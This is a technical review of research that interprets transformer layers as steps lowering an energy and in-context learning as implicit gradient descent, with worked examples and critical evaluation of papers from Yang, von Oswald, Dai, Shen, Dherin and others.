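Yang and colleagues started from existing transformers and looked for an energy that would fit them. They worked with encoders, which have no mask, and simplified each layer to

Y ← ReLU[softmax(Y W_a Yᵀ) Y W_f]

The rows of Y are the token vectors, W_a sets the attention scores, and W_f and the ReLU stand in for the feed-forward layer.

"Transformers from an Optimization Perspective" lists four obstacles to reading a transformer's layers as steps that lower an energy. First, tokens interact, and earlier work had handled this only for fixed patterns of interaction or without the softmax. Second, attention and feed-forward layers seem to lower different energies, and lowering one can raise the other. Third, the non-linear function in each layer needs its own explanation. Fourth, an energy seems to require symmetric weight matrices, but training can produce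 asymmetric ones.

For the first obstacle, they proposed an energy that depends on the distance between each pair of tokens:

E₁(Y) = −Σᵢⱼ exp(−½‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²) + ½‖Y‖²

Each pair contributes −1 when its two tokens coincide and almost nothing when they are far apart, so the first term falls as tokens move together. Gradient descent on this term moves token i towards token j with weight exp(−½‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²). Expanding the square, as in the Bayesian reading, turns this weight into exp(yᵢ·yⱼ) times a factor for the length of each token's vector. Moving each token to its own weighted average of all the tokens, using these weights, is softmax attention with an adjustment for length. The adjustment disappears if all the vectors are equally long.

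The theorem states that this update never increases E₁, and leaves it unchanged only at a stationary point. This is not quite right as printed, because the attention update uses the slope of E₁'s first term but not its second. For example, the update moves three one-dimensional tokens from 30, 31 and 31 to 30.55, 30.77 and 30.77, which raises E₁ from 1403.57 to 1404.32. The claim about stationary points also fails, because attention leaves two identical tokens unchanged even though shrinking both would lower E₁.

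The update never increases the first term. If the vectors all have the same length, averaging them cannot produce a longer one, so the second term cannot increase either. The descent result therefore still holds when the update is ordinary softmax attention.

A more worrying problem is that this energy is lowest when every token is at zero, which erases all the differences between words. Even without the second term, the energy is lowest when all the tokens in a text are identical. A language model that fully minimised this energy would be useless, so the energy can describe the direction of a few steps but hardly the goal of the computation.

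### The other three obstacles

Suppose a network alternates between gradient steps on two energies, f(y) = ½(y − 1)² and g(y) = ½(y + 1)². Their sum is lowest at y = 0, where it equals 1. If y starts at 3 and the step size is 0.5, the sum falls from 10 to 1.25 after one step on f and one on g, and to 1.02 after the next pair. It then rises and settles at 1.11, because each step undoes part of the other. Yang and colleagues prove more generally that, under suitable conditions, alternating steps lower the combined energy until they come within some distance of the minimum, where the energy may go up. Smaller steps shrink this region.

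The ReLU is easy to include because it solves a small optimisation problem. It replaces negative numbers with zero, which gives the nearest vector with no negative entries. Yang and colleagues represent it with a penalty that is infinite if any entry is negative and zero otherwise.

Yang and colleagues left the last obstacle, asymmetric weights, mostly unsolved. Their energy gives a layer in which the attention matrix has the symmetric form W_aW_aᵀ and the feed-forward matrix is also symmetric. This restriction is partly due to the symmetry theorem, but asymmetric weights can also rule out descent altogether. A layer that turned every vector by 90 degrees would return all of them to their starting points after four applications, so no energy could fall at every step. Yang and colleagues cite results showing that symmetric networks can imitate asymmetric ones if their vectors have enough entries.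 An ordinary transformer therefore has a symmetric substitute, but this does not give an energy for the transformer itself.

If all the layers lower the same energy, they must also use the same weights, whereas each layer of an ordinary transformer has its own. Yang and colleagues point to constructions in which layers with shared weights simulate layers with different weights, but these again replace the original network with a larger one.

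### Falling energy without training

Yang and colleagues tested their account on two collections of texts labelled by sentiment, IMDB and SST2. They built 12-layer transformers with symmetric weights and computed the energy of each layer's output, averaged over 200 randomly chosen test texts. The average fell at every layer, both in networks trained for 2,000 steps and in networks with random weights.

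The energy used for the trained networks replaces ‖Y‖² with ‖Y − X‖², where X is the network's input. This pulls the vectors towards this input and so prevents the collapse described above. It also connects the input to later layers.

The experiment supports the theory in one respect, since the falling curves suggest that the theorems' conditions, which are hard to verify on real text, usually hold in networks of this type. However, the curves provide no evidence about learning, because random weights produce them as well. Each network lowers an energy defined by its own weights, and the decrease is mostly due to the architecture. Training may still have made the energy more useful, for example by placing texts with similar sentiment near the same minimum. Testing that would require comparing where the trained and random networks end up.

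### Layers derived from compression

Researchers in the "white-box transformer" programme choose the objective first and derive the layers from it. Yaodong Yu and colleagues introduced the programme's main architecture, CRATE, in 2023 and tested it mainly on images. Its objective, called sparse rate reduction, favours token vectors that are varied as a whole but lie close to a few learned subspaces, and that have few non-zero entries. Variety is measured by a coding rate, roughly the number of bits needed to record the vectors to a given precision. Each layer first takes an approximate gradient step to reduce the coding rate within the subspaces, and this step works much like attention. The layer then takes one step of a standard algorithm for finding sparse vectors, in place of the usual feed-forward layer.

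A layer derived from the coding-rate objective may not lower the coding rate once the network is trained. For a single number z, the coding rate is ½ log(1 + z²), up to constants, and its slope is z/(1 + z²), or about z − z³ when z is small. A descent step therefore subtracts a multiple of z and adds a multiple of z³. CRATE's attention-like operation comes from the added term, which on its own pushes z away from zero and raises the coding rate. The layer lowers the rate only if enough of the subtraction remains.

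Yu and colleagues measured the coding rate and the sparsity at successive layers of trained networks and found that both mostly improved with depth. In 2024 Yunzhe Hu, Difan Zou and Dong Xu argued that it was still unclear whether CRATE optimises its objective in practice. They analysed the layers one by one, derived alternative versions, and found that the objective's value predicted how well a network performed on new images better than several standard measures did, including ones based on the size of the weights. This is more informative than a fall in the objective from layer to layer because it distinguishes one trained network from another, though all the networks compared were variants of CRATE.

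### Giving each token its own energy

Two recent papers return to language models and avoid the problem of moving keys by treating the other tokens as fixed. Ren, Ouyang and colleagues (2025), in *Attention as Intrinsic Optimizer*, consider a token z, the other tokens hᵢ and a matrix W. Their energy is

F(z) = −τ log Σᵢ exp(z·Whᵢ / τ)

This is the Hopfield energy without the squared length of the query. A gradient step now adds the weighted average to z, as a real transformer layer does, instead of replacing z with it. The step equals ordinary softmax attention if W is the product of the query and key matrices and the value matrix is a multiple of W. Ren and colleagues derive linear attention, a popular simplification, in the same way from a different energy.

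They argue that fixing the other tokens matches how language models generate text, since a model stores and reuses the keys and values of earlier tokens. This is true within a layer, but each layer stores its own keys and values, so the energy still changes from one layer to the next.

Removing the squared length also leaves F with no lower bound. If the values of Whᵢ are 2, 1 and 0, for example, F keeps falling as z grows. Ren and colleagues show that the minimum lies on the boundary of whatever region z may occupy, so something else, such as the normalisation of vectors in a real transformer, has to limit z. F is also concave, so a step of any size against its gradient lowers it. Here too, a layer that meets the condition on the value matrix would lower F even with random weights.

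That condition is restrictive. An ordinary head can match tokens on one feature and copy another, for example by finding the subject of a sentence and copying whether it is plural. If the value matrix is a multiple of W, the head can copy only the features it used for matching.

*Revisiting Transformer Layer Parameterization Through Causal Energy Minimization* (Xu, Couturier and colleagues, 2026) imposes this condition on a new design and tests how it affects performance. Each token has its own energy, which depends only on that token and the ones before it, so the energy is compatible with the causal mask. For attention with several heads, the energy is a sum of terms like F. For attention to be a gradient step on this energy, each head must use one matrix for both keys and values, and another for both queries and writing the output. A similar energy for the feed-forward layer requires its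 first and last matrices to be transposes of each other.

The energy for the feed-forward layer depends on the token's starting vector h as well as on the vector x that moves. Without further restrictions, any layer that turns h into h + f(h) could be read as a step that lowers such an energy, which would make the reading trivial. The energy −f(h)·x has gradient −f(h) with respect to x, so one gradient descent step of size 1, starting at x = h, reproduces the layer exactly. The tied matrices are informative only because Xu and colleagues restrict the form of the energy.

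The trained models had 86 to 162 million parameters, with some at 256 million. The baselines were models in the style of Llama, a widely used family of language models. Tying the matrices removed about half of the attention parameters and a third of the feed-forward ones. Tying only the attention matrices raised perplexity only slightly. Tying the feed-forward matrices gave worse results, but widening those layers to restore the original number of parameters gave a modest improvement over the baseline.

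If a layer is a step that lowers an energy, a second step within the same layer might help, and Xu and colleagues found that it did. With two steps, tied attention could beat the Llama baseline with fewer parameters, and the gap for feed-forward layers narrowed. Applying an ordinary attention or feed-forward layer twice brought little or no benefit, and with attention it sometimes hurt performance. Models made entirely of the new layers, with two steps each, performed about as well as Llama models of the same dimensions.

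This is the best evidence in these papers that a designer can learn something specific from thinking about energies, but it has limits. In language models, three or more steps gave no consistent further gain, and Xu and colleagues suspect this is because longer sequences of steps are hard to train. On a small artificial regression task, going from one step to two reduced the test error from 0.0119 to 0.0092, while eight steps reached only 0.0088 and used more than three times as much computation as two. Learned adjustments to the direction of the steps, modelled on methods that use curvature, made little difference. The second step helped in networks with tied matrices, which ordinary transformers do not have.

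### Borrowing faster optimisers

If a transformer performs gradient descent, a better optimisation algorithm should give a better transformer. In 1983 Yurii Nesterov published a method that keeps a running velocity and evaluates the gradient at a point slightly ahead of the current one. On smooth convex problems, its error after t steps shrinks in proportion to 1/t², compared with 1/t for plain gradient descent. Ren and colleagues built transformers that treat each layer's output as a gradient and feed it into Nesterov's method. Zimin, Polyanskiy and Rigollet independently did the same in *YuriiFormer*.

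Both groups compared their designs with ordinary transformers trained on the same data. The table gives the loss on held-out text. Losses cannot be compared between the groups because they used different texts.

| Design and text | Parameters | Ordinary transformer | With Nesterov's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ren and colleagues, MiniPile | 160 million | 2.559 | 2.551 |
| Ren and colleagues, MiniPile | 300 million | 2.440 | 2.424 |
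| *YuriiFormer*, OpenWebText | 124 million | 2.990 | 2.920 |
| *YuriiFormer*, OpenWebText | 354 million | 2.758 | 2.702 |

The improvements are small. Ren and colleagues' larger model needed 15.3% less text to match the loss the ordinary model reached after 3 billion tokens. Its results on other tasks were mixed, rising from 61.2% to 62.2% on questions about everyday physics but falling from 39.4% to 38.5% on elementary science questions. The larger YuriiFormer improved from 35.5% to 36.8% on a test of choosing plausible continuations and from 45.4% to 48.5% on the same science questions, with worked examples in the prompt.

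The YuriiFormer models were larger than their baselines. Each takes a starting velocity for every token from a separate learned table, which adds 38.6 million parameters to the smaller model and 51.5 million to the larger one. The headline parameter counts leave these out. Looking up a table entry takes little computation, so the comparison is still fair in computation. But some of the gain may come from giving the network a second learned vector for each token. The natural control would be an ordinary transformer with the same extra table.

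Momentum also changes the network in a way unrelated to energies. Ren and colleagues show that with momentum, the final vector is the initial one plus a weighted sum of all the earlier layers' outputs, with more weight on earlier layers. An engineer might try such a sum simply because it lets information from early layers persist. In the YuriiFormer experiments, the older heavy-ball method, which has momentum but doesn't look ahead, did almost as well as Nesterov's method. Its losses were 2.925 and 2.705, so nearly all of the gain came from momentum rather than from Nesterov's look-ahead.

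Ren and colleagues' third design is based on Newton's method but follows its source less closely than the others do. Newton's method uses curvature to step towards a point where the gradient is zero. On a concave function like F, it moves in the opposite direction from gradient descent and raises the energy. Ren and colleagues drop the minus sign, arguing that the learned matrices can absorb it, and simplify the curvature. Their model had a slightly lower loss than the ordinary one, 2.434 against 2.440 at 300 million parameters, but its layers don't minimise F by Newton's method.

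A variant in the YuriiFormer appendix shows that we can infer little from these losses about whether the layers lower or raise an energy. It subtracts the attention and feed-forward outputs from the velocity, where the other designs add them. If those outputs were fixed gradients, this would turn descent into ascent. On a collection of simple children's stories, the variant reached a loss of 1.080, close to the best Nesterov design's 1.078 and better than the ordinary transformer's 1.106. Training can reverse the sign of a layer's output matrix, so the network can learn whichever direction is useful.

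Zimin and colleagues accept most of this. They do not claim that transformers consistently minimise or maximise a fixed energy, since the value matrices can make tokens attract or repel one another and different layers may do different things. They describe optimisation algorithms as "design analogies rather than literal solvers". By that modest standard they succeeded, because the analogy led to an architecture that works better.

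None of these gains shows that ordinary trained transformers lower an energy. The new designs work even though their layers fail the conditions for being gradients, and other explanations predict the same improvements. Xu and colleagues' tied models meet the conditions, but their success shows only that a transformer can meet them and still perform well. The weights of ordinary models would provide more direct evidence. For each head, the energies in both papers require the product of the output and value matrices to be proportional to the product of the query and key matrices. The architecture doesn't force this relation, so if it held after training, the network would have learned it.

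## In-context learning as gradient descent

One popular explanation of in-context learning is that a network's layers perform gradient descent as they process the examples in the prompt. On this account, the network's activations contain a smaller model, and each layer reduces that model's error on the examples. This error is obviously connected to the task, unlike an energy computed from token vectors.

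The claim that transformers learn in context by gradient descent has versions of very different strength. It may mean only that some weights would make a transformer do this, or that training actually finds such weights, or that a transformer with any weights can be described as doing this. Papers have often offered evidence for one version as support for another.

### One layer as one gradient step

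The clearest algebra comes from von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*. Their prompts contain N examples, each an input xᵢ with its answer yᵢ, followed by a query x whose answer is missing. A linear model with weights W predicts Wx, and its squared error on the examples is

L(W) = (1/2N) Σᵢ ‖Wxᵢ − yᵢ‖²

One gradient step of size η from starting weights W₀ changes them by

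ΔW = −(η/N) Σᵢ (W₀xᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢᵀ

If W₀ is zero, the prediction for the query after this step is

ΔW x = (η/N) Σᵢ yᵢ (xᵢ·x)

The right side is an attention head without the softmax. The query is x, the keys are the inputs xᵢ, the scores are their dot products, and the values are the answers multiplied by η/N.

To make a layer compute this, von Oswald and colleagues put each input and its answer into a single token, (xᵢ, yᵢ), and chose these matrices, with a semicolon between rows:

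W_K = W_Q = [I 0; 0 0]  W_V = [0 0; W₀ −I]  P = (η/N) I

The key and query matrices keep each example's input xᵢ and discard its answer yᵢ. The value matrix computes the error W₀xᵢ − yᵢ, and P, which multiplies the head's output, sets the step size. A transformer layer adds its output to the token it started from, so each example (xⱼ, yⱼ) becomes (xⱼ, yⱼ − ΔWxⱼ), where ΔW is the weight change from one step of gradient descent. Subtracting ΔWxⱼ from the answer leaves the same error as adding ΔW to the weights would. The layer therefore takes a step without storing the new weights, and another layer can then take the next step.

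Suppose the examples are 1 → 2 and 2 → 4, the query is 3, and η is 0.2. The gradient step moves the weight from 0 to 0.1 × (2×1 + 4×2) = 1, which predicts 3 for the query. The attention head gives the examples scores of 3 and 6 and outputs 0.1 × (2×3 + 4×6), which is also 3. The correct answer is 6. The remaining errors on the examples are 1 and 2, so a second layer adds 0.1 × (1×3 + 2×6) = 1.5. This raises the prediction to 4.5, the same as after two gradient steps.

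This proves that suitable weights exist. A layer with random weights would also combine the inputs and answers, but the result generally wouldn't be a step that reduces the squared error.

Even with the right weights, one step from zero does not show which loss is being minimised. When W is zero, the linear loss −(1/N) Σᵢ yᵢ·Wxᵢ has the same gradient as the squared error, so it gives the same prediction. The two differ from the second step onwards, because the squared error's gradient shrinks as the errors do, while the linear loss would add the same amount to the prediction at every layer and soon overshoot. Von Oswald and colleagues also note that the one-step formula is a form of kernel smoothing, an old statistical method that predicts from a similarity-weighted combination of known answers. They consider that description too limited because it fits only a single layer.

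### What training found

Von Oswald and colleagues then trained a single linear attention layer and examined the weights it learned. Each task had ten examples with ten numbers per input, and a newly drawn linear rule produced the answers. The training objective was the squared error on the query's answer, averaged over tasks, with no term for the error on the examples.

On 10,000 new tasks, the trained layer's predictions were almost the same as those of one gradient step with the best fixed step size. The derivatives of the two sets of predictions with respect to the query also nearly matched, with a cosine similarity close to 1 (the cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way). The weights agreed as well, which is evidence that the outputs did not match by coincidence. Multiplying one matrix product by a constant and dividing another by it does not affect the layer, and after the researchers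 corrected for this, the learned matrices closely resembled the constructed ones. Averaging the two sets of weights left the loss unchanged. The trained layer and the gradient step also got worse in the same way on inputs larger than any in training.

Layers trained on a very small fixed set of tasks failed to align with gradient descent, while layers trained on more than about 2,000 tasks aligned almost perfectly.

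Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma (2023), in *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner*, explain why training arrives there. They assume n examples whose inputs have d independent Gaussian entries, a Gaussian linear rule, and answers with noise of variance σ². Under these assumptions, every set of weights that minimises the training loss makes the layer output

η Σᵢ yᵢ (xᵢ·x)

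for one particular positive η, so it implements one gradient step from zero.

The proof rewrites the training loss as a constant plus the average squared distance between the weights the layer in effect applies to the query and the weights given by ridge regression. Ridge regression adds a penalty on large weights to the squared error, and its solution is the Bayesian estimate for these data. Computing that solution requires inverting a matrix built from the examples. A linear attention layer can only multiply and add, so the closest it can get to the ridge solution is a gradient step.

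For these data, their expression for η simplifies to 1/(n + d + 1 + σ²). With ten noiseless examples of ten numbers each, η is 1/21, and the expected squared error on the query falls from 10 (for a prediction of zero) to about 5.2. One gradient step is optimal for this layer, but it is much less accurate than exact least squares, which would reduce the error to zero.

The algorithm depends on the data. If the inputs vary more in some directions than in others, the best layer preconditions the gradient, meaning that it multiplies the gradient by a fixed matrix suited to that variation. If the answers come from a non-linear function, such as a neural network with random weights, the best layer still takes a gradient step on a linear regression. Mahankali and colleagues suggest that the architecture prevents the layer from using any more complicated structure in the answers.

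A theorem about the lowest loss does not guarantee that training reaches it. Mahankali and colleagues report that concurrent work by Zhang and colleagues proved, for a similar setting, that training with infinitely small steps converges to a global minimum. Together, these results show that training one linear layer on this family of tasks produces gradient descent on the examples, even though the training objective does not include it. Training plays no such role in the softmax entropy theorem, which holds before training starts.

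### Deeper networks and GD++

A stack of linear layers could take several gradient steps, one per layer. But when von Oswald and colleagues trained such networks, the networks did better than the same number of ordinary gradient steps, and their derivatives no longer matched those of gradient descent.

The researchers found a better match with an algorithm that they named GD++. At each layer it takes a gradient step and also changes the inputs:

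xⱼ ← (I − γXXᵀ) xⱼ

where X is the table of all the example inputs and γ is an adjustable number. This helps because gradient descent is slow when the inputs vary much more in some directions than in others. A step size small enough for the strong directions hardly moves the weights in the weak ones. If λ is the strength of a direction (an eigenvalue of XXᵀ), the transformation changes it to λ(1 − γλ)². With γ = 0.1, strengths of 1 and 4 become 0.81 and 1.44, so their ratio drops from 4 to 1.8.

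One may object that, with enough adjustable parameters, some variant of gradient descent will resemble almost anything. The parameter γ was free to take whatever value made the algorithm fit, and GD++ was introduced only after plain gradient descent had failed. Fitting a network of two repeated layers took one extra number, and fitting a network of five separate layers took a step size and a γ for each layer.

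This objection is weak for the repeated layers. According to the paper, the researchers tuned η and γ by training GD++ on the regression tasks, as they did the transformer, so they did not tune for the close agreement between GD++ and the transformer. The trained weight matrices also contain γ where the construction puts it. Its value was 0.179 for prompts of 10 examples and 0.029 for prompts of 100, close to the values that would best even out the directions. The construction also explains why single layers learned plain gradient descent rather than GD++. A layer changes the inputs and the answers at the same time, so the changed inputs cannot help until the next layer.

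The objection is stronger for five separate layers. GD++ matched their outputs almost perfectly, but simple rescaling did not align their weights with the construction, and averaging the two sets of weights raised the loss. Some theory supports the general idea. Mahankali and colleagues describe a result by Ahn and colleagues that a generalised form of GD++ corresponds to a critical point of the training loss, where its slope is zero. Training could therefore settle there, though a better solution may exist.

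Gradient descent may also be the wrong description of what deep networks do. Von Oswald and colleagues point out that the transformation resembles the first terms of a series for inverting XXᵀ, the matrix one inverts to solve a regression directly. *The Alchemy of Thought* (Narnoli and Surdeanu, 2026) cites evidence from Fu and colleagues (2024) that transformers implement something closer to Newton's method, which converges much faster than gradient descent. Both proposals concern networks that learned to do regression, and in both, the networks reduce the error on the examples layer by layer.

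### Bringing back the softmax

The original construction has a problem with softmax attention, which real transformers use. In the example with 1 → 2 and 2 → 4, a softmax head at temperature 1 outputs a weighted average of 2 and 4, which is 3.9 for the query 3. For the query −3 it outputs 2.1, although the doubling rule gives −6. An average of two positive answers is always positive, and multiplying it by a constant cannot make its sign match the query's in both cases.

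Von Oswald and colleagues found that a single softmax head could not match the performance of a gradient step. Two heads did much better, and the mechanism was visible in their weights. For small scores, exp(s) is roughly 1 + s, so a softmax head behaves like a linear one with an unwanted constant added. A second head with opposite scores has the same constant, so subtracting one head from the other removes it. In the example, the difference between two such heads is 1.8 for the query 3 and −1.8 for −3. The trained heads nearly cancelled the constant in this way, but they still had difficulty reaching the loss of a gradient step, and they matched the step less precisely than linear attention did. Networks that normalise their token vectors, as language models do, also matched it less well.

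Softmax helped in another experiment, where the inputs and answers were separate tokens, as they would be in text. A two-layer network first copied each answer into the token of its input and then took one gradient step. The researchers could not train this network with linear attention alone and had to put a softmax in the first layer.

Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (2025), in *Softmax ≥ Linear*, changed the task instead of trying to cancel the softmax. They asked a layer to classify points on a sphere, where each point belongs to the class of the nearest of several hidden directions. Suppose that every input has length 1. Then exp(x·xᵢ/σ²) is proportional to the kernel

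k(x, xᵢ) = exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖²/2σ²)

which measures similarity and fades with distance. Gradient descent can work with a kernel by replacing each input with a long, possibly infinite, list of features whose dot products equal k. Starting from zero, one such step on the classification loss gives each class a score from

(η/n) Σᵢ yᵢ k(x, xᵢ)

where yᵢ marks the class of example i with a 1 and the others with 0. The softmax head computes the same sum divided by Σᵢ k(x, xᵢ). Dragutinović and colleagues treat this division as part of the step size, which they call a "context-adaptive learning rate".

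The identity is right, but that step size is unusual because it depends on the query as well as the examples. A query with many similar examples gets a smaller step than one with few. Each query therefore gets a different update, whereas ordinary training would apply the same update for every query. Dividing a kernel sum by the total similarity is exactly kernel smoothing, and the gradient language seems to add little for a single layer.

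In their experiments, trained linear and softmax layers closely followed the constructed solutions, and softmax did better on difficult versions of the task. They attributed this advantage to the shape of the kernel and the changing step size. The failure on regression is compatible with the success on classification because a weighted average suits answers that are proportions of nearby classes, but not answers that can grow without limit or change sign.

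### Rewriting a pretrained model

None of these networks had been trained on ordinary text. In *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022) applied the idea to pretrained language models and made the stronger claim that in-context learning is implicit fine-tuning of the model itself.

They start from the form of a gradient update. When gradient descent trains a linear layer, it adds to the layer's matrix a sum of terms eᵢxᵢᵀ, where xᵢ is a past input and eᵢ is an error signal that comes from the loss. Next they drop the softmax from an attention head. The examples in the prompt then contribute

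Σᵢ vᵢ (kᵢ·q) = (Σᵢ vᵢkᵢᵀ) q

to the output for a query q. The sum in brackets has the same form as a gradient update, with values for error signals and keys for inputs. Dai and colleagues therefore call the values "meta-gradients" and describe the model as a "meta-optimizer".

This rewriting is available for every linear attention head, whatever its weights. Any values and keys give a gradient step of size 1, from any starting matrix W, on the loss

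ℓ(W) = −Σᵢ vᵢ·(Wkᵢ)

Any linear attention head can be written as a gradient step on a linear loss, even if the head is untrained or the prompt contains a shopping list. The loss has no minimum, and lowering it need not bring any prediction closer to a correct answer, so calling the values gradients on this basis is a matter of definition. In the regression networks, the values were the errors of a linear model, or the answers if that model started from zero. That was a discovery, because the weights could have been different. Any softmax head can also be written as a kernel gradient step on the linear loss, with a step size that depends on the query, because the exponential of a dot product is a kernel. Training determines whether the head's keys represent inputs and its values represent answers.

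In addition to their algebraic argument, Dai and colleagues compared in-context learning with explicit fine-tuning in two GPT-style models of 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, on six text-classification datasets. They fine-tuned for one pass on the same examples as the prompt, in the same order, and changed only the matrices that produce keys and values. The paper lists four properties that the two procedures share. Three of them (the same training information, the same order, and an effect limited to attention) follow from this setup, and the fourth, that "both perform gradient descent", restates the algebra.

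The measurements are stronger evidence because they could have come out differently. In-context learning correctly answered 86% of the cases that fine-tuning had corrected in the smaller model, and 89% in the larger one. But in-context learning was also much more accurate in general, so it would have got most of these cases right under almost any mechanism. On one set of film-review sentences, for example, the smaller model scored 92.7% with examples in the prompt and 73.9% after fine-tuning. A second test compared the changes that the two procedures made to the attention layers' outputs. The average cosine similarity was 0.19 in the smaller model and 0.23 in the larger one, while random changes scored about zero. These similarities are low for supposedly equivalent procedures. Random changes are also a weak baseline, because any two procedures that improve performance on the same task may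 push the outputs in somewhat similar directions.

### The untrained model

*In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (Deutch, Magar and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison with a better baseline, a network with random weights. Such a network has not acquired in-context learning, so any similarity between its "in-context" and fine-tuned behaviour must have some other source.

Deutch and colleagues also corrected the measures. Dai and colleagues had scaled each output vector to length 1 before computing how it changed. With this scaling, two unrelated random changes can have a cosine similarity of 0.25 if they are large enough, which is higher than either of the reported averages. Without the scaling, the average for the smaller model fell from 0.19 to 0.10. For attention, the original measure compared the scores themselves, but both procedures may have left most of the scores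 nearly unchanged. Deutch and colleagues compared the changes in the scores instead.

Averaging their results over the five datasets on which they tested the baselines gives these cosine similarities:

| Smaller GPT model | Change in attention outputs | Change in attention scores |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| Only embeddings and normalisation trained | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Untrained | 0.09 | 0.15 |

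For attention outputs, training made no difference, which removes the main support for implicit fine-tuning. For attention scores, the trained model did better on average, though not on every dataset, and its similarity was still low. This result is less one-sided than the paper's summary, according to which untrained models do at least as well.

Deutch and colleagues also identified a structural reason to doubt the equivalence. When a model reads a prompt, each layer's computation depends only on the layers before it, whereas in fine-tuning a layer's gradient also depends on the layers after it. They designed a variant of fine-tuning that removes this dependence on later layers by turning each layer's output directly into a prediction and updating the layer on that prediction's error. Over all six datasets, the variant raised the similarity of the changes from 0.10 to 0.17 for outputs and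 from 0.27 to 0.34 for scores. The researchers call the results mixed and could not rule out irrelevant causes, such as the variant's larger updates.

Their retest does not affect the regression results. They point out that "gradient descent" in those results means descent on a small linear model whose gradient has a simple formula, whereas Dai and colleagues meant the gradient of the whole transformer. A network could implement the first without implementing anything close to the second. The similarity measures also assume that every layer performs its own part of the descent, so they could miss a looser correspondence.

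### LLaMA-7B

*Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (Shen, Mishra and Khashabi, 2024) criticises both lines of work. It distinguishes in-context learning that a model was trained to do from in-context learning that emerges. The regression networks saw only sequences of examples followed by a query, and were trained only to answer the query correctly. A language model trains on ordinary text, where such sequences are rare, and acquires the ability even though nobody designed the training to produce it. A proof about the best weights for the first kind of training does not carry over to the second.

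This is their best argument. Their comparison of weights is less convincing. If inputs and answers each take up 4,096 numbers, the size of a token vector in the language model LLaMA-7B, the constructed key and query matrices each have 4,096 non-zero entries out of 67 million. In LLaMA, the proportion of entries close to zero was far lower. But the construction is one of a large family, as von Oswald and colleagues had said. Rotating the coordinates of the token vectors would fill the constructed matrices with non-zero entries without changing what the layer computes. In the product of the key and query matrices, half of the singular values (the factors by which it stretches different directions) would still be equal and the other half zero. This property is more telling, but counting zeros does not test for it.

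Shen and colleagues also observe that the constructed P contains 1/N, so it should change with the number of examples, but a model's weights are fixed. This problem did not arise for the trained regression layers because the number of examples stayed the same throughout training.

Shen and colleagues next argue that language models are sensitive to the order of the examples, whereas gradient descent on a whole batch is not, because it adds up the examples' gradients. They confirmed the models' sensitivity by giving LLaMA-7B eight news-classification examples in ten different orders and measuring how much its output probabilities varied. This rules out full-batch gradient descent as an exact description of in-context learning, along with the one-layer construction, which also sums over examples. Deutch and colleagues reply that gradient descent does depend on order when it takes the examples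 one at a time, as it did in the fine-tuning that Dai's group used. The reply is correct but incomplete, because Shen's group had tested two methods of this sort, stochastic gradient descent and Adam, and found that the model's in-context predictions were considerably more sensitive to order than either.

Finally, the researchers gave LLaMA-7B between one and eight examples, either in the prompt or as fine-tuning data, and compared accuracy and the ten most probable next tokens. They fine-tuned by running gradient descent on the whole model, on only the value matrix of one middle layer, or on only that of one late layer. In-context learning differed from every version of gradient descent on every measure and was generally more accurate. On the news dataset, fine-tuning reached 42% accuracy with eight examples and needed 512 to reach 69%.

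Some of these differences may have little to do with the hypothesis. Shen and colleagues fine-tuned for 200 passes over a handful of examples, which invites overfitting, whereas a network that took one step per layer would stop after a few dozen steps. They also compared fine-tuned models with one another, and found that most pairs with different step sizes or numbers of passes shared few top tokens. Since gradient descent runs often differ from each other on this measure, a difference on it between gradient descent and in-context learning is weak evidence against the hypothesis. The researchers could not search all the possible smaller models inside LLaMA, and they concede that their target, an equivalence for any pretrained transformer and any well-defined task, may be too strong. Their conclusion that the equivalence "remains an open hypothesis" is fair given these tests.

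### An update that always exists

In *Learning without training*, Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) prove that a prompt has exactly the same effect on a transformer block as a change in the block's parameters. Unlike earlier researchers, they do not try to find particular weights.

A block consists of an attention layer followed by a feed-forward network whose first step is to multiply by a matrix W. Let a be the attention output for the query alone and a′ the output when the context is also present. The network then computes Wa′ where it would have computed Wa. To get the same result without the context, W must change by some ΔW that satisfies (W + ΔW)a = Wa′. Many matrices do, and the smallest one, measured by the sum of its squared entries, is

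ΔW = W(a′ − a)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

For instance, if W is the single row (2, 1), a is (1, 1) and a′ is (3, 0), then Wa is 3 and Wa′ is 6. The formula gives ΔW = (1.5, 1.5), so W + ΔW is (3.5, 2.5), which also gives 6 when applied to a. The theorem assumes only that a is not zero. It holds for any prompt and any weights, including untrained ones, and for other kinds of layer that take in context in place of attention. The theorem also extends to stacks of blocks, and in a test on a ten-layer network the two computations agreed to about one part in a million.

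If the context arrives one token at a time, the updates form a sequence, and Dherin and colleagues show that each change is a gradient step on a loss specific to that token. They note that any sequence of matrices can be written as gradient steps on suitably chosen linear losses, by the same method used to write attention values as gradients. They say the result is interesting for the form of the update, which measures how much each new token alters the attention output. They also say that the network never computes these updates.

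Whether the updates amount to learning therefore depends on the weights. With linear attention and specially chosen weights, Dherin and colleagues recover one exact gradient step on squared error, as in the earlier construction. In a transformer trained on linear regression, they found that the implicit updates reduced test error much as fine-tuning on the same examples did, and that the two kinds of update pointed in similar directions. An untrained control would be valuable here, given how the comparison in GPT models turned out. Dherin and colleagues also replaced attention with a recurrent network, which usually learns less well from context. As the prompt grew, the recurrent network's implicit updates kept fluctuating, while those of attention shrank towards zero. The theorem applies equally to both networks, so it cannot explain why one learns better than the other.

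ΔW also differs from a fine-tuning update because it depends on the query, through a and a′, so each query has its own update. Dherin and colleagues tested whether a single update could replace them all by fitting one matrix to the updates of up to 100 queries. In a one-layer network trained on regression, this matrix also worked well for new queries once it had been fitted to enough updates. The algebra does not guarantee this result, and it may not hold for prompts in ordinary language. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) extends the theorem towards more realistic transformer blocks, but its experiments also use linear regression, and it leaves models trained on language for later work.

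### Gradient descent or nearest neighbours

Recent behavioural tests on language models have not settled the question either. Narnoli and Surdeanu gave three models (GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-7B-Chat) prompts with up to 30 labelled texts and compared their answers with those of two classifiers that used the same texts. One was logistic regression, which they chose to represent gradient descent. The other was k-nearest neighbours, which takes a vote among the most similar examples. When the examples were relevant to the query, the models often agreed with both classifiers, and on average slightly more with nearest neighbours.

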